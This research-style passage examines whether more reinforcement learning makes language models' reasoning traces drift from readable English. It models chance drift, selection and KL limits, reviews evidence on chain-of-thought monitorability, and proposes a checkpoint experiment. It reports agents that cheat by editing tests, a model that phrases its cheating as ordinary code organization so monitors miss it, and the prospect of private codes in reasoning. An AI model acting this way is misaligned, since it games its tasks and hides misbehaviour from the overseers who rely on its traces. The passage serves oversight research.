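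*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, gives a reason to expect the opposite, although the two papers share several authors. Language models learn from human text, so the reasoning traces that help them most are probably in human language. If so, reinforcement learning will reinforce readable traces, and more of it should entrench them.

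Knowing that the reward does not depend on readability is not enough to tell which view is right. If two traces earn the same reward, the reward favours neither, however long training runs. More training can change the balance between them only through something else, such as luck, a small difference in usefulness, the tendency to repeat what is already common, or a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

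### Four things that more steps could do

Take again the model that writes 15 readable correct traces for every drifted one. Suppose first that the two really are equally useful. Each batch will still contain slightly too many of some wordings and too few of others, and the update reinforces whatever was there. If every update nudges the model's wording by a small distance s in a random direction, the nudges partly cancel, and after n updates the typical distance from the start is

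distance = s × √n

Four times as many steps take the model twice as far from its starting point. Two runs from the same starting model drift independently, so they end up about 1.4 times (√2) as far from each other as either is from the start.

When the choice is between two fixed wordings, the wandering eventually stops at one of them. The drifted trace starts as 1 in 16 of the correct traces. If updates leave that share unchanged on average, the average across many runs stays at 1 in 16, so about 1 run in 16 eventually settles on the drifted trace. A model with 1,000 independent wording choices like this would settle permanently on the drifted wording in about 60 of them. A second run would also do so in about 60, but only about four would be the same in both runs.

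The odd usages would be no more frequent overall than before, when the model broke each habit one time in 16. Drift accumulates only if sampling keeps producing new variants. Most new variants will probably be further from ordinary English, because there are many more ways to misuse a word than to use it normally.

Selection for a real advantage works much faster. Suppose training repeatedly keeps the correct traces and refits the model to them. If readable traces succeed 80% of the time and drifted ones 84%, each round multiplies the odds of a drifted trace by 84/80, or 1.05. After 20 rounds, readable traces still outnumber drifted ones by about 5.7 to 1, so a person checking the outputs might notice very little. The two are equally common after about 56 rounds, and after 111 drifted traces outnumber readable ones by 15 to 1.

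This gives an S-shaped curve, which flattens when the model has nothing more to gain. For instance, if training rewards brevity, dropping articles helps only until there are none left. Separate runs should drift in similar ways, because the same advantage affects all of them. But selection can just as easily favour readability. If the two success rates are swapped, the drifted trace nearly disappears, as Baker and colleagues expect. The readable word "wait" followed a roughly S-shaped curve in R1-Zero's traces.

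Sharpening changes the wording early and then slows as the success rate approaches 100%. Late traces should contain few words or constructions that were rare in early ones, whether the model started by favouring clear prose or rigid shorthand.

Drift levels off under a binding KL penalty, meaning one strong enough to limit how far the model moves. In the earlier example with a fixed reference model and a beta of 0.1, the odds in favour of the readable trace stop falling at 8.2 to 1. Halving beta lowers that level to 4.5 to 1.

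| What drives the change | Distance from the starting wording | Two runs from the same start | Accuracy after a rewrite in plain English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Keeps growing, roughly as √steps | Further from each other than from the start | Little change |
| Selection for an advantage | S-curve that ends when the gain runs out | Drift in the same direction | Falls if the drifted wording helped accuracy |
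| Sharpening | Early change, then nearly flat | Settle on the same common wordings | Little change |
| Binding KL penalty | Levels off at a height that depends on beta | Level off at similar distances | Depends on what else was driving the drift |

A real run can combine all of these, perhaps with sharpening in the first few hundred steps and slow selection afterwards. A single flat curve is hard to interpret because the curve eventually flattens in three of the four rows.

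### Steps, rollouts, compute and difficulty

What a developer increases also matters. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, with 512 rollouts per step and 1,000 tokens per rollout. If the rollouts grow to 10,000 tokens, generating them takes at least ten times the compute, but the model still gets the same number of updates and grades. If the developer instead divides the same 512,000 rollouts into 8,000 steps of 64, the model gets eight times as many updates, but each is noisier because it averages over fewer rollouts.

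Chance wandering depends mainly on the number of updates and how noisy they are. Selection depends on the size of the advantage and the total strength of the updates, and the KL limit depends on beta. Sharpening nearly stops once the model solves all its training problems, and starts again if the developer adds harder ones. None of these depends directly on compute, the quantity Korbak and colleagues use in their prediction, so two developers could each use ten times more compute and get quite different amounts of drift.

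Harder problems also affect how models write their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks where a model needs to think out loud from tasks where it only tends to. A model that needs to think out loud can't solve the task by writing meaningless text, but it could still use a shorthand that works. If Sullivan and Koller are right, new ways of writing are most likely to appear on tasks that are new to the model.

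### At most one bit per rollout

There is a limit on how much a developer can teach a model through right-or-wrong scores. If a rollout succeeds with probability q, its score carries on average

−q × log₂ q − (1 − q) × log₂(1 − q) bits

This peaks at 1 bit when q is 50%. It falls to 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 at 99%, because a grade that the model nearly always earns carries little information. If every rollout in a GRPO group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update.

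DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. If each step included 512 rollouts, the run had about 5.3 million rollouts, and their correctness scores could carry at most 5.3 million bits. That is about two-thirds of a megabyte, or one bit for every 126,000 of the model's weights. Supervised training can carry far more. A single word from a human writer carries 6.6 bits if the model gives it a probability of 0.01.

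So the reward can't specify a new language in much detail. Choosing one arbitrary replacement for a word from a vocabulary of 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits, or at least 14 rollouts used for nothing else. Even so, 5.3 million bits would be enough to replace all 10,000 words about 40 times. The limit makes a private code an unlikely use of the reward, though not an impossible one, because the model also has to learn which reasoning works from the same few bits.

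This limit doesn't apply to chance drift, because the content of that drift comes from sampling. Suppose a trace has 1,000 tokens, each chosen with an average of half a bit of randomness. The trace then contains about 500 random bits, and a single bit of reward determines whether the update reinforces them. Two runs with identical questions and graders can therefore develop different vocabularies that no grade specified. A 10,000-token trace would contain about 5,000 random bits for the same single bit of reward, so a developer who scales up by lengthening traces could plausibly increase chance drift without increasing the information the reward can provide.

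### Measurements within a single run

A better way to study the effect of more training is to follow one model through it. Drift increased with training in two such cases: o3 used "watchers" more often in later checkpoints, and nonsense appeared late in the longest SPAR run. Neither case gives much evidence about the shape of the curve relating drift to training. The same odd tokens also recurred across seeds in the SPAR runs. Random drift through a large vocabulary would rarely produce this repetition, but a shared starting model and a high sampling temperature might.

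Baker and colleagues found the opposite trend in a related quantity, the share of an agent's cheating that a monitor caught. They trained the agent, which was smaller than OpenAI's best models, to repair code, and allowed it to cheat by editing the tests. The monitor, a fixed GPT-4o model, read only the agent's reasoning. As training continued, the agent cheated more often, but the monitor's catch rate rose to nearly 100% because the agent wrote about its plans more openly. The reward didn't penalize this openness, and outcome training alone evidently didn't make the reasoning too obscure for GPT-4o.

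This is a measure of monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect some property of the model's behaviour, and it can change without any change in readability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also measures monitorability, and studies how it changes with reinforcement learning, pretraining and how long a model thinks.

Researchers have also tracked controllability, a model's ability to obey instructions about its own trace, such as writing only in lowercase. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports that controllability fell more than tenfold while a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on maths. Sharpening might explain this, since a model that has settled into one way of reasoning may be less able to use another. But Tomek Korbak, now at OpenAI, has said that controllability rose during the reinforcement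 learning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, unlike in earlier models (*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, 2026). A trend measured in one training run of a small model had apparently reversed in a frontier model within a few months, and trends in readability may be no more reliable.

### What successive products show

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card reports the clearest measured change in wording between released models. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of this coding model and counted the non-Latin-script tokens in its reasoning.

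| Model | Non-Latin share of reasoning tokens | In a 10,000-token trace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 (an early version) | 0.012% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% | 55 |

The share fell slightly and then rose about 46-fold, so it didn't grow steadily from one model to the next. Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense as replacements for English ones, and in those cases someone who knew the language could still read the sentence. Foreign words were also more common when the reasoning had degenerated into repetitive loops, so part of the increase may reflect more looping. One researcher who thinks drift is the default has cited this model to argue against blaming each odd trace on a fault in one company's training, because such explanations never predict the next case. That criticism is fair, but the claim that drift will occur in some form is also too vague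 to predict much.

Most of the evidence on Astra concerns monitorability, so it needs more careful interpretation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests where neither model was asked to hide anything. For most trace lengths, a monitor that read only the trace did worse with Astra. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to shorter traces that leave out evidence the monitor needs, including more empty or nearly empty traces. In several tests, much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length.

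Monitorability can fall substantially without any drift in language if the model leaves more of its traces empty. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour when the model writes a trace and 20% when it doesn't. If the share of empty traces rises from 5% to 40%, the overall detection rate falls from 86.5% to 62%, even though the traces the model does write are as clear as before.

Some of the decline involved wording. On coding tasks that the model could pass only by cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same trick as ordinary code organization. OpenAI calls this phrasing somewhat more ambiguous and less legible. A reader can understand every word and still miss the cheating, so the phrasing reduces what the trace discloses more than it reduces readability.

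OpenAI includes findings from the UK AI Security Institute, which looked at readability more directly. Astra's reasoning was generally understandable, but it was more compressed than that of GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 and contained more phrases with unclear meanings. The institute thought that some of these phrases, though not all, would make sense to a reader with the right context. It had little time and tested only single-turn questions, but there were preliminary signs that the reasoning might be less legible later in longer tasks. These findings are modest evidence of drift towards a terser style that is still far from a private language.

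In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives three causes for the company's growing difficulty with monitoring. Models now mix reasoning with messages and tool use, some of which developers have to supervise. They are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. None of these causes is a change in the meaning of words. Pachocki also points out that if developers don't supervise the trace, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Developers who leave the trace alone for this reason also give up direct pressure to keep it readable.

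Many other developers' models reportedly reason in fairly ordinary English, which makes a simple link between capability and unreadable text harder to defend. Roytburg and colleagues compared 12 open models by how much their partial traces helped two much weaker models. More accurate models tended to produce less useful traces, but the correlation was weak, at −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th in usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy, ranked 1st and 3rd, while Magistral-Small, a much less accurate model, ranked last.

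A trace written in clear language can still do badly on this test because it skips steps. Accuracy is a poor measure of how much reinforcement learning a model has had, since a larger base model can be more accurate with less. DeepSeek had also deliberately made R1's traces readable.

### Why products can't isolate the effect of scale

Companies usually change the pretraining data, base model, tasks and supervision between model releases, as well as the amount of reinforcement learning. For example, Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm over the model's use of looped Transformers, which process the same text several times before producing a token. This lets a model do more reasoning outside the trace. Several of the experts worried mainly that other companies would take the technique further, and didn't necessarily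 think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

Korbak attributes the drop in monitorability to greater intelligence, and rules out architecture and direct pressure on the trace. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* questions this explanation because the drop was larger than earlier trends suggested. It also raises other possible causes, including accidental pressure on the trace and pretraining data that now contains many discussions of how companies monitor their models. Because there is only one drop and at least four possible causes, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed.

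Released models are also a selected sample. Korbak and colleagues suggest that if monitorability gets worse during training, a developer might prefer to release an earlier checkpoint. If companies follow this sensible advice, their released models will look more stable than their training runs. A company might also clean up its traces before release, or add safety training that makes the traces stranger, as seems to have happened with o3.

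### A test that would separate the explanations

A much better test would use checkpoints from a single training recipe. Researchers would start several runs from the same pretrained model with different random seeds and reward only the final answer. They would save checkpoints at 100 steps, 200, 400 and so on, doubling up to at least 12,800, which makes it easier to tell a square-root curve from one that levels off. The runs would have no length penalty, language reward or safety training, and no reward for a pleasant final answer, since that could also affect the trace. Every checkpoint would answer the same unseen questions at the same temperature and on the same properly configured servers.

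The researchers would need to score readability separately from everything else. Emmons and colleagues offer an inexpensive method, in which a language model with a fixed prompt rates the legibility and coverage of existing traces. They expect the prompt to need revision as new kinds of trace appear, but an experiment would have to use the same prompt for every checkpoint. They also advise against using the scores in training, because a model may learn to score well without becoming easier to monitor. Training on them would also add the direct pressure that this test is supposed to exclude. Human readers would still have to check what common words mean, since an automatic rater could easily pass a fluent trace in which "Redwood" means any tester.

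Comparing training runs with different random seeds would separate chance from selection. If the runs end up further from each other than from the starting model, and the gap grows with the square root of the number of steps, chance is the likely cause. If every run develops the same shorthand, the shorthand probably offers some advantage, or the starting model already tended to use it. The researchers could distinguish these two explanations by checking how common the shorthand was in the starting model.

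The last part of the test is to rewrite each trace in plain English, give it back to the checkpoint that wrote it, and see whether the model still gets the answer. Rewriting can lower accuracy just because the new text is unfamiliar to the model, so early traces are needed as a control. Suppose the rewrite lowers an early checkpoint's accuracy from 60% to 57% and a late checkpoint's from 80% to 72%. The late checkpoint loses 5 points more, which suggests that the model has come to depend on its drifted wording. If it had lost only 3 points, the drift would probably have no function, and a developer could hope to remove it with little loss of accuracy.

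The rewriter must not solve the problem itself, or it would hide the loss. It would be safer to use a model too weak to answer the questions alone and have people check a sample of its rewrites for missing or added steps. The strongest evidence of a working private code would be a trace from late in training that even careful readers can't translate, but that reliably leads the model that wrote it to the right answer.

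To test whether a KL penalty is limiting drift, researchers could continue training from the same late checkpoint with beta unchanged, halved and set to zero. If drift resumes only when the penalty weakens, the penalty was limiting it. They could use the same branching to test larger groups, which should reduce random drift, or harder problems. A frontier developer that can't repeat a whole run five times could still run five short continuations from a checkpoint it already has.
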